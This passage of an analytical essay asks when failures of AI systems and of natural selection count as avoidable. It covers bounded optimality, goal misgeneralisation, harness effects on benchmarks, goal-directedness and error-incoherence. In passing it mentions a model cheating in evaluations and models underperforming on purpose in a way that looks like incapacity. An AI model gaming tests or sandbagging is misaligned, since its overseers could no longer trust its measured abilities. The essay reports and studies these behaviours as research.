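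This argument excuses too much. If we hold fixed everything that produced the act, we can compare the program only with itself, so its shortfall is zero whatever it does. A chess program that resigned on the first move of every game would be as blameless as Deep Fritz. The argument would also excuse Kramnik if physical laws fixed his queen move in advance.

Simon noticed that every model of rational choice has to assume which variables the organism controls and which it must take as given. He added that some of the givens may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", such as the speed at which it can move or calculate. This assumption affects our judgement of competence, so we have to say what we are holding fixed. For a program, that might include the hardware, the code and, in a neural network, the learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

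Suppose that a neural network sorts 88% of letters correctly. With some invented figures for the alternatives, we get four different shortfalls for the same network:

| Held fixed | Best possible score | Shortfall | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, code and weights | 88% | 0 points | Nobody |
| Hardware and code | 93% | 5 points | Whoever trained the network |
| Hardware | 96% | 8 points | Whoever wrote the code |
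| The budget for buying hardware | 99% | 11 points | Whoever chose the machine |

All four are correct, and they are useful to different people. Someone who can retrain the network but not rewrite it can gain 5 points. "Avoidable" here means that a better alternative existed among those we allowed to vary, not that the network had a choice when it misread a letter. People who think stupidity requires such a choice can call the network badly trained and accept the same figures.

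A better program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Better weights for the network exist, but the engineers might have needed ten times as much data to find them. To judge the engineers, we would have to treat their training method as the program and their data, money and time as the machine, and then ask whether another method would have found better weights with the same means. We should judge the designers of the boat-racing program the same way. If an hour of watching practice races would have exposed the bug, their shortfall was avoidable even on a tight schedule.

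Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, for telling whether a program is badly conceived or just slow. In its simplest version, a program meets the standard if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They built a general mail-sorting program that did not depend on how often letters arrived. On a machine four times as fast, it beat the programs designed for each particular pattern of arrivals. A faster machine could therefore improve the general program, but it would not help a sorter that put every letter in the same bin.

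### Is natural selection stupid?

Unlike the mail-sorting program, which engineers could have written differently, natural selection has no designer. People who study optimisation have still seriously called it stupid, partly because of the resources it uses.

Yudkowsky, in *Optimization*, proposes measuring an optimiser's power by how hard it would be to match its result by chance. We list all the possible outcomes, count those that rank at least as high as the actual one, and calculate

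power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

A result that only one possible outcome in 1,024 could match takes 10 bits of optimisation, and a result that only about one in a million could match takes 20. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangements of those atoms would be a car, so the Corolla represents a great deal of optimisation, although the same atoms could make faster and safer cars. The number of bits depends on which alternatives we count, and it would be far smaller if we compared the Corolla only with other working vehicles. The measure also needs a consistent ranking, so it gives no answer where variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A.

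By this measure, natural selection is extremely powerful, since it has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build. But as a reader pointed out below the essay, if we ignore the resources a search uses, the best method is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing an optimiser's power by the resources it used, and calls intelligence "efficient optimization". He says evolution is stupid by human standards because it needed a planet full of organisms and billions of years, while engineers get results with vastly less time and material.

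Dividing by resources gives odd results, however, because the returns from searching diminish. Suppose someone tests random designs from a very large collection and keeps the best. Each doubling of the number of tests adds about one bit. One test yields 1.44 bits on average, while 1,000 tests yield about 10.8 bits, or 0.011 bits per test. By this ratio, the searcher's intelligence falls by a factor of more than 100 even though the method stays the same. Any process that has run for billions of years will probably have a low ratio. To compare two searches fairly, we should give them the same resources and see which gets further, as bounded optimality requires.

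The resources behind engineers' results are also hard to measure. Another reader remarked that the same person could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but little more than a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science. If we count those among engineers' resources, we should perhaps also count their brains, which natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

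Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* makes a stronger claim, that evolution is "stupid in an absolute sense". His evidence is how selection gave animals their motives. Selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, including copies carried by its relatives. An engineer with the same aim might have built animals that wanted only to spread their genes and worked out how to do it themselves. Selection instead produced animals that enjoy fat, sugar and sex, because these pleasures used to go with having surviving offspring. Humans kept the pleasures and invented contraception. Yudkowsky also mentions the vertebrate retina, which no sensible engineer would have designed back to front, with nerve fibres in the path of the light.

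These are failures by the standard of spreading genes, but Yudkowsky's own explanation suggests that they were hard to avoid. An animal that wanted only to spread its genes would need to know what spreads them, and he admits that without detailed knowledge it would fail badly. People discovered natural selection less than two centuries ago. The knowledge could in principle have been inborn, but selection cannot redesign a whole brain at once. It works only through the actual consequences of each change, so it could not favour an arrangement for benefits that would appear only after many more changes.

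Suppose organisms with designs A, B, C and D leave 1, 3, 2 and 6 offspring respectively, and a mutation can change a design only into its neighbour in the alphabet. A population that starts at A will move to B and stay there, because C is worse. An engineer with the foresight to see that D was better would accept C for a while to reach it.

A search without foresight might do better than selection did if it sometimes kept a slightly worse design. This would let the population reach D, and something like it happens in small populations, where a harmful variant can spread by luck. But if D left only one offspring instead of six, keeping the worse design would reduce the number of offspring and gain nothing. When a search without foresight reaches B, it has no information that distinguishes these two situations. Whether keeping worse designs helps therefore depends on how often a better design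 lies beyond a worse one.

The same goes for other features that might have been different, such as the mutation rate. A different rate might have produced better-adapted organisms over the history of life, but to establish this we would have to compare natural selection with other blind searches. Yudkowsky compares it with engineers, and nothing on Earth could run the engineers' program until animals with foresight had evolved. We also cannot separate the machine from the program as we can with a computer, because variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction are both the machine and the program.

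Calling evolution stupid is fair if it means that selection is a slow and wasteful designer compared with people, but unproven if it means that selection fails in ways it could have avoided. *Stupidity of Evolution*, a short wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, calls evolution stupid because it searches slowly and can reach only a small part of the space of designs. The entry then says it is a wonder that an optimiser without a brain works at all, which suggests a much lower standard than engineers have to meet.

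### No policy suits every world

The four designs illustrate a more general result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Suppose a searcher may open two of three boxes, each either empty or holding a prize. There are eight possible arrangements, which we count equally. The first box the searcher opens holds a prize in four of them. In two of the other four, the second box holds a prize, whichever box the searcher chooses. Every method therefore finds a prize in six of the eight arrangements, even one that uses the contents of the first box to choose the second.

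David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem for optimisation in 1997. They proved that any two searches that never test the same option twice do equally well after the same number of tests, averaged over all possible problems of a given finite size. This might seem to imply that no search is ever stupid, since its poor results on some problems are offset by good results on others.

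That conclusion would be right only if all arrangements were equally likely. If we know that the prize is usually in the left-hand box, opening the other two is a bad policy. Natural selection also benefits from a regularity, because organisms that differ by a small mutation usually have similar prospects. If every mutation gave an organism entirely random prospects, descendants of successful parents would do no better than anyone else. The theorem therefore allows some searches to be better than others in our world, but only because they suit the problems they are used on.

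Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids the theorem's equal weighting by giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. But its ranking of agents can depend on the weights. Suppose two agents do equally well except in two environments, which have weights 1/2 and 1/4. Agent A earns 1.0 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.3 and 1.0. Agent A then ranks higher, with a weighted total of 0.55 to B's 0.40 across the two environments, but swapping the weights would put B ahead by 0.575 to 0.35.

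| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 |
| Weights 1/4 and 1/2 | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.075 + 0.50 = 0.575 |

A is more intelligent with the first weights and B with the second, although neither agent has changed. The weights can change in this way if we switch to another reference machine, which in effect means describing the environments in another programming language.

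Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how extreme the effect can be. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had proposed as an ideal of intelligence. AIXI assigns a starting probability to every environment a computer could simulate, updates the probabilities as it learns, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. This requires more computation than any real machine could do, but the theory assumes AIXI can do it, so limited resources cannot explain its failures.

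AIXI fails if its starting probabilities are bad enough. Leike and Hutter choose an arbitrary policy that a computer could follow and give a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then keeps to the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero. It never finds out that the penalty isn't real, because it would have to depart from the policy to do so. Leike and Hutter call these starting probabilities a "dogmatic prior".

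In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict a series of ones and zeros and is rewarded for each correct prediction. With the dogmatic prior, it follows a policy that gets only a third of them right, while tossing a coin would get about half right. Each prediction is still the best choice according to AIXI's beliefs, so the fault lies in its starting probabilities and with whoever chose them. If we judge AIXI on this task, it has a large avoidable shortfall, because the same agent would do much better with more sensible starting probabilities.

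Leike and Hutter's result "Some AIXIs are Stupid" states that an AIXI with a suitably bad prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence, as measured with some other set of weights. We can get a similar result by keeping AIXI fixed and choosing the weights to suit. We find AIXI's first action, then put nearly all the weight on an environment that never gives any reward after that action but gives full reward after any other. Other weights give almost any policy a very high score. Even an agent that does nothing can come very close to the maximum.

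We might hope to escape the problem by avoiding weights altogether. A policy is *Pareto optimal* over a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This seems a modest requirement, and a policy that failed it would be hard to defend. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it if the set includes all computable environments. The proof takes four steps:

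1. Suppose that a rival does at least as well as our policy everywhere and better somewhere. The two must then act differently after some history that both of them could reach.
2. Construct an environment that reproduces this history and then looks at the next action. It pays the full reward for ever if the action is the one our policy takes, and nothing for ever if it is any other.
3. This environment is computable, because a program for it only has to store a finite history and one action.
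4. Our policy does better there than the rival, so the rival does not do at least as well everywhere.

Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they favour one policy over its rivals. Even the policy of resigning every chess game on the first move has one, in which resigning brings endless rewards and playing on brings none. The environments in the proof are quite simple, so excluding very complicated ones would not solve the problem.

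One reasonable reply is that nobody should take such environments seriously. Leike and Hutter themselves say we should regard the programming languages behind their bad priors as unnatural. But it is difficult to say what makes a language natural. One proposal is to accept only languages that a short program can translate to and from some reference language, but then we have to choose the reference language. Another researcher looked for a natural choice by treating all languages even-handedly, according to how easily each can imitate the others, and found that the calculation has no solution.

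These results weaken the case for a universal scale of intelligence more than they weaken ordinary judgements of competence. To judge a chess program, we need to know the rules, the time limit and the likely opponents. We can ignore a world that rewards resignation, because the program will never play there. The avoidable shortfall also depends on the circumstances we specify, since V(l, M, E) is undefined until someone specifies E and its probabilities.

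How far the digger wasp falls short, for example, depends on how often we assume someone moves her cricket. If this happens once in a million deliveries, inspecting the burrow every time may be the best routine a wasp's nervous system can run. If it happens at every delivery, as in Fabre's experiment, a wasp that stopped after two or three inspections would do better. The wasp's critics and defenders can agree on every observation and still disagree about which environment she should be ready for.

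## Telling avoidable failures of AI systems from other failures

An experimenter can move a wasp's cricket but cannot return the wasp to the start of the day and run the same delivery again. With AI systems this is usually easy. Testers can give one model the same task hundreds of times, change a single condition and compare the results, so they can often find out why it failed. Four questions separate most of the causes:

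1. Was the system pursuing the task by which we are judging it?
2. Did it have the information the task needs, or a way to get it?
3. Does it succeed once we remove an obstacle that isn't part of the task?
4. If we run it again, does it make the same mistake or different ones?

The order helps because there is little point in asking what stopped a system from doing something it was not trying to do.

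### Whether it was pursuing the task

In the computer game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which earned the reward during training just as well as going for the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

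The designers could not have detected the problem from high scores on the training levels, because seeking the coin and seeking the end wall lead to the same moves there. Moving the coin elsewhere does not fully settle which goal the agent has, since an agent that sought the coin but could recognise it only beside the end wall would also run past it. More practice at jumping would not help in either case, but training with coins in varied places might help in both, so the designers can act without knowing which explanation is right.

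Language models receive their task in words, but training may also have given them other aims. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which can conflict with a request for high precision. A hasty answer could then fail the user's goal while meeting the trained one. As with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, we have to choose a goal before we can count the failures. A model may also do badly on purpose, a risk that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) mentions, and this can look like incapacity.

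### Whether it had the information

Suppose an agent tidying a company's files deletes a folder the accountants still need. A forum post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests three explanations for failures like this. The agent may have received a warning about the folder at the start and lost track of the warning during a lot of other work. It may never have received the warning, although it could have got it by asking one question. Or it may have had the warning in view and misjudged how much it mattered.

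The post proposes a way to tell these failures apart. Testers repeat the warning just before the agent deletes anything, and if it now spares the folder, it had lost track of the warning. They also give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, and if it asks and then stops, it had failed to look. If it deletes the folder despite both changes, its judgement was at fault. The post reports no results from such tests. Repeating the warning also suggests to the agent that it is important, so an agent that had remembered the warning but thought it trivial might now obey it, and testers would wrongly conclude that it had lost track.

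The deletion was avoidable if one easy question would have told the agent about the accountants, even though the agent acted sensibly on what it knew, but not if nobody could have told it. Agents sometimes fail even when they have the information in front of them, as GPT-5's results in Haznitrama and colleagues' box-opening test showed.

### Information that people cannot see

Sometimes a system uses information that its users do not know is there. Imperceptibly altered pictures that fool image classifiers, known as *adversarial examples*, may be such a case. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers that misclassify them to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Gary Marcus has used them to argue that deep learning is superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who quote both criticisms, prefer the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They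 Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues.

Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that a trained network misread them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each picture with the misreading. The labels looked wrong to people. But a new network trained on these pictures did much better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary pictures, although people cannot see them.

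On this account, the network that classifies the altered dog as a cat is responding to real evidence that people don't use. That fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's comparison with optical illusions. It is a fair reply to someone who infers from the error that the network has learned nothing, but it does not answer the objection that the network is unfit for use. If a car's vision system classifies an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, the passengers are in danger even if the network has detected a real pattern in the paint.

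The cause matters to whoever has to repair the network. If the network has learned patterns that are useful in ordinary pictures, training it on more ordinary pictures won't teach it to stop using them. Engineers can instead train it on altered pictures with the correct labels, so that relying on those patterns no longer improves its accuracy. If they could have afforded this and it would have worked well enough, the misread sign was an avoidable failure on their part.

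### Whether an obstacle got in the way

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, and Kramnik could recognise a mate in one even though he missed one in Bonn. A single failure therefore isn't enough to conclude that a system lacks an ability. But the distinction is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that a failing system has hidden competence. To support that claim, we have to identify what prevented the system from succeeding, remove it and see whether the system then succeeds.

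The obstacle also has to be incidental to the task. Many of the language models in Kolasani and colleagues' chess games lost because they sent invalid actions, so a tester who wanted to know how well they played chess could reasonably simplify the action format. Showing the models a chess engine's top-ranked move would improve their results even more, but the results would then reflect the engine's skill at chess rather than theirs.

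Looking for an obstacle is especially worthwhile when a system does hard things but fails at apparently easier ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described such a case. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and aim of each game by playing (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026).

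OpenAI suspected the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns the model's actions. It turned on two settings in its own harness, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning from turn to turn and one that condensed long conversations. Sol's scores tripled. It now solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

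OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation that runs the test later found a large effect too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for one model in two harnesses:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps as it plays | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed |
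| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | about $26,000 | about $19,000 |

More reasoning effort did not make up for the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Astra can evidently work out nearly all of these games, and most of its failures in the standard harness seem to have come from losing its earlier work.

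Whether those failures were avoidable depends on what we hold fixed. Someone free to choose the harness could have gained 37 points and saved about $7,000, so limited resources don't excuse the failures. If we hold the standard harness fixed, the question is whether Astra could have kept better notes. The two scores don't show this, but we could test it by giving Astra advice on note-taking in that harness.

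ARC Prize still has good reason to report the lower score, because people comparing companies need results from the standard harness, which does not depend on features that one company designed for its own models. TNW describes how news reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Much of that gap came from the difference in harnesses, but readers could easily have attributed all of it to ability.

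### Whether it used the ability it had

A model can also have the ability, the information and suitable equipment, and still not do its best. Everitt and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

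Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that scores 1 has done as well as its abilities allow, but it may still have done badly.

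The difficult part is finding out what full use of its abilities would achieve. In Everitt and colleagues' tower task, the model does not know how tall the blocks are, but it can measure them as often as it likes with an inaccurate instrument. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors.
2. They simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size on every block and then always stacks the two that it thinks are tallest.
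3. They compared the model's real towers with the simulated ones.

Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness. The models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none was newer than early 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was only part of a larger task. The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop in accuracy. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities should have allowed. Since this encouragement contained no information about blocks, the improvement is further evidence that the model had not been using all of its ability.

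Low goal-directedness is different from low ability. GPT-4o executed building plans almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan, so it scored lower for goal-directedness. No model did the combined task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness because they built about as well as when building was their only task.

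The method assumes that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones, and that they understand how the parts of a large task fit together. The logs mostly support the second assumption, although in some tasks the models needed a reminder that their first idea might not be the best. If a model were equally careless on small and large tasks, Everitt and colleagues would mistake its carelessness for a lack of ability and give it a score near 1. The avoidable shortfall does not have this problem, because its standard does not come from the model's own results, but nobody can calculate it for a large language model.

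### Whether the errors repeat or scatter

Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question many times, starting afresh each time, and is right in 70% of runs. This is better than guessing, so the model apparently has some relevant ability, which we can use to remove some of the errors. If the errors in different runs are independent, a majority vote of five runs will be right about 84% of the time. If the model is right in only 30% of runs, the same vote will be right about 16% of the time. Repetition therefore helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. Five runs also take five times as much computation as one, so we have to ask whether the extra runs were practical.

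Statisticians split error into *bias*, the part that remains when we average over many runs, and *variance*, the part that changes from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) used this split to study how AI systems fail. It calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. This is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time, and close to 1 if nearly all of its error comes from variation between runs.

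The study builds on a 2023 hypothesis by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, that behaviour becomes less consistent as intelligence increases. This contrasts with the common worry that a highly intelligent machine would pursue a wrong goal with great consistency. He tested the hypothesis with a survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including animals, famous humans, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single fixed goal could explain their behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

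The survey measured opinions, and only eleven people did the ranking. They may also have rated cleverer creatures as less coherent because those creatures' goals are harder to recognise. A sea anemone does few things, so one goal seems to explain them all.

Hägele and colleagues used repeated tests instead of opinions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questionnaires about safety. They ran each question or task at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples that came before each question, using ten sets of examples with three runs each.

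The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer and on tasks where they took more actions. Questions that prompt longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different runs of the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

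Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, which means they improved more at heading for the right point on average than at reaching it reliably.

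### What the split can and cannot tell us

The forum writer RobertM objects in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that "incoherence" is a misleading name for a share of error. A nearly perfect model counts as highly incoherent if its few errors vary, while a broken one that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent. A simple case shows how far this goes. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one in a proportion p of runs. With the Brier score, one of the measures that Hägele and colleagues used, which adds up the squared differences between the given and correct answers:

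- error = 2(1 − p)
- variance = 2p(1 − p)
- bias² = 2(1 − p)²
- error-incoherence = variance ÷ error = p

On such a question, error-incoherence equals the proportion of right answers. A model that is right in 90% of runs scores 0.9 and one that is right in 10% scores 0.1, so the better model is rated as far more incoherent.

This does not explain away the finding about length. Models were less accurate on questions that took longer reasoning, so for a single question of this type we would expect less incoherence under the formula, but Hägele and colleagues found more. The finding also does not follow simply from harder tasks producing more mistakes, although one reader thought it did. A model could just as well give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, which would raise the bias instead.

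*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for why answers scatter more in long runs than in short ones. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only a few of the possible answers to a question, while a long one may justify many. The scatter would then come from the questions, whatever model was answering. This is a good objection to conclusions about how models work, but a user can still treat unusually long reasoning as a reason to run the question again.

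Replying to RobertM, the researchers accepted that their term had caused confusion and revised their blog post. One of them suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They still think the errors of more capable systems on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, provided nobody trained the system to pursue that goal. RobertM thinks we can learn almost nothing about superintelligent systems from experiments on such small or limited ones.

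RobertM's most useful point for diagnosing a failure is that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the step-by-step experiment did badly because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. An error that appears in all 30 runs could result from incapacity, missing information, a faulty harness or a different goal, so we need the earlier questions to tell which. Repeating an error across runs is also not yet persistence in error as Lieber and colleagues mean it, because each run starts afresh and receives no correction from the one before.

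Scatter in a system's actions is also ambiguous, because varying one's behaviour is often the best policy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. We should therefore check whether the variation makes the results worse, not just whether the actions vary.

When errors scatter around the right answer, averaging several attempts works as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and combined them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so combining ten answers left about a tenth of it, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging often doesn't work for actions, because an agent that has deleted a folder may be unable to undo that and try again.

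### One failure from start to finish

Everitt and colleagues print part of a run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had to divide five blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. It measured each block once and got these readings:

| Block | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 9.65 cm | 5.26 cm | 10.17 cm | 10.29 cm | 11.32 cm |

It then wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but would carry on for now. Its towers were less even than they could have been.

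By these readings, the best arrangement puts d and e in one tower and the other three blocks in the other. That choice depends on d being taller than c, and their readings differ by only 0.12 cm. The instrument's typical error is a tenth of a block's height, or about 1 cm for blocks of this size. If two blocks are 9.5 and 10 cm tall, single readings will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 14%.

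The model seems to have been pursuing the task, because it began by restating the instructions and then measured every block. A trained preference for finishing quickly may have competed with the task, and stopping early was not a failure by the standard of that preference. But we can judge the run by whether the towers were even, because that is what the users asked for.

The system lacked accurate heights, but that does not excuse the failure, because it had a way to get them and its own remark shows that it knew more readings would help. Nine readings of each block would have taken 45 steps, and runs usually had room for around 100.

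The task's random disturbances, which changed some of the model's actions and inserted irrelevant text, could have spoiled a well-planned tower, but Everitt and colleagues trace the poor result in this run to the inaccurate measurements. Gemini 1.5 Pro was able to measure repeatedly, since it took more readings per block when estimating a height was the whole task.

We cannot tell from one run whether a failure repeats. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task with each number of blocks, and the models usually took too few readings. Because the errors in the readings are random, a model that consistently takes too few might still choose the wrong blocks in one run and the right ones in the next. Someone who looked only at the finished towers could attribute most of the error to variance and recommend a vote between several attempts, although it would be simpler to make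 the model take more readings before it builds.

This failure was avoidable, judged by the goal of building even towers, because the model could have carried out a better policy in the allotted steps. That judgement depends on each reading having reduced the reward only slightly. If each had used up a large part of the reward, measuring every block once might have been the best policy, and the same uneven towers would have been bad luck.

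## What a guarantee against avoidable failure would have to contain

We could judge Gemini 1.5 Pro's uneven towers only after it had built them, but a guarantee has to hold before a run begins. "Dumbness-avoidance property" has no standard definition, but we can define it using the avoidable shortfall.

### The general form

For a goal U, a machine M and a set of environments E, a program l has the property if

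Pr[ V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where:

- V is the average value by the goal U, and l_opt is the best program that M can run;
- ε is the largest shortfall we are willing to accept;
- δ is the largest acceptable chance that the shortfall exceeds ε.

The chance comes from random factors in making the program, such as which examples its makers trained it on. If ε is 5 points and δ is 0.01, a program made this way has at least a 99% chance of being within 5 points of the best.

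Nobody can calculate the shortfall of a large language model, so existing guarantees compare the system with an easier standard, such as a policy already in use or the best of a short list of options. Each of these guarantees could be part of a larger one, but a system can satisfy any one of them and still look stupid.

### Losing something for nothing

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. A trader sells it B, then A, then C, so the agent ends up with what it began with but has 3 fewer units. After 30 trades, it has lost 30 units.

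Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson uses such cases in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to defend requirements of rationality. He argues that an otherwise rational agent that broke one of these requirements would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face.

A clause of *non-dominance* forbids this. It requires l to be Pareto optimal over E among the programs that M can run, which means that none of them does at least as well as l in every environment in E and better in at least one. We have to limit E, because every policy passes if E includes all computable environments. The clause is weak even with that limit. If one program scores 100, 0 and 0 in three environments and another scores 99 in all three, neither dominates the other, so the first may pass.

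Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization* that going round a cycle is stupid unless the states along the way are valuable in themselves. A reader of the essay gave the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers him food, water or a good book every few hours. He will not make the same choice each time, and that isn't stupid. If the agent with A, B and C gets more than 1 unit of enjoyment from each new possession, its 30 trades were worth the money. To apply the clause, we therefore have to say whether U covers only what the agent ends up with or also what happens on the way.

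### Whether capable agents must be coherent

Some AI researchers draw a much stronger conclusion from money pumps. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would avoid dominated policies and must therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of some numerical score. They often say that "coherence theorems" prove this.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that none of the theorems they cite does so. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem is not about dominated policies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

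People's preferences may be incomplete. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may not prefer either to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

She can have a gap and still avoid a money pump if she never chooses an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Without this rule, she could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and be a dollar worse off. Under the rule, she refuses the second swap because she has already turned down the egg with the dollar. Following the rule never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), she knows which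 trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a similar rule that Petersen published in 2023, and Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, also concludes that the expected-utility argument fails.

Critics reply that an agent following the rule may look from outside just like one with complete preferences, since it acts consistently with its earlier choices. Critics also object that the rule only replaces an assumption about preferences with several about memory and foresight. Thornley accepts the second objection, but answers that an agent with many gaps in its preferences could still behave quite differently from one that maximises expected utility.

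For a guarantee, the second reply matters more, because real agents often don't know what offers are coming. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It chooses C over A, then pays a penny to move to B and another to move to A, which it could have had at the start for nothing. If it had known about the later offers, it would have taken A immediately. If it had no way of knowing, the loss was not an avoidable failure. The guarantee therefore doesn't need to include completeness, only a requirement that the agent use whatever foresight it has.

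Coherence would not rule out stupidity, because even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) collected choices between pairs of outcomes from 23 language models and found that preference cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% for the largest. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter coherence condition and found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset. Under this condition, a model that chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it breaks the condition without having a cycle, because its usual choices still put A first and C last. The two findings are therefore compatible. The second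 is evidence that random noise around a single ranking cannot explain the models' choices, but it is not evidence that a trader could take money from them through a cycle of trades.

### Low regret and a floor

Non-dominance does not limit how long a system may go on making a poor choice. We can do this by limiting its *regret*. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study regret in a standard problem named after slot machines. In each round the system chooses one of several options and observes only the reward from that one. After n rounds, its regret is

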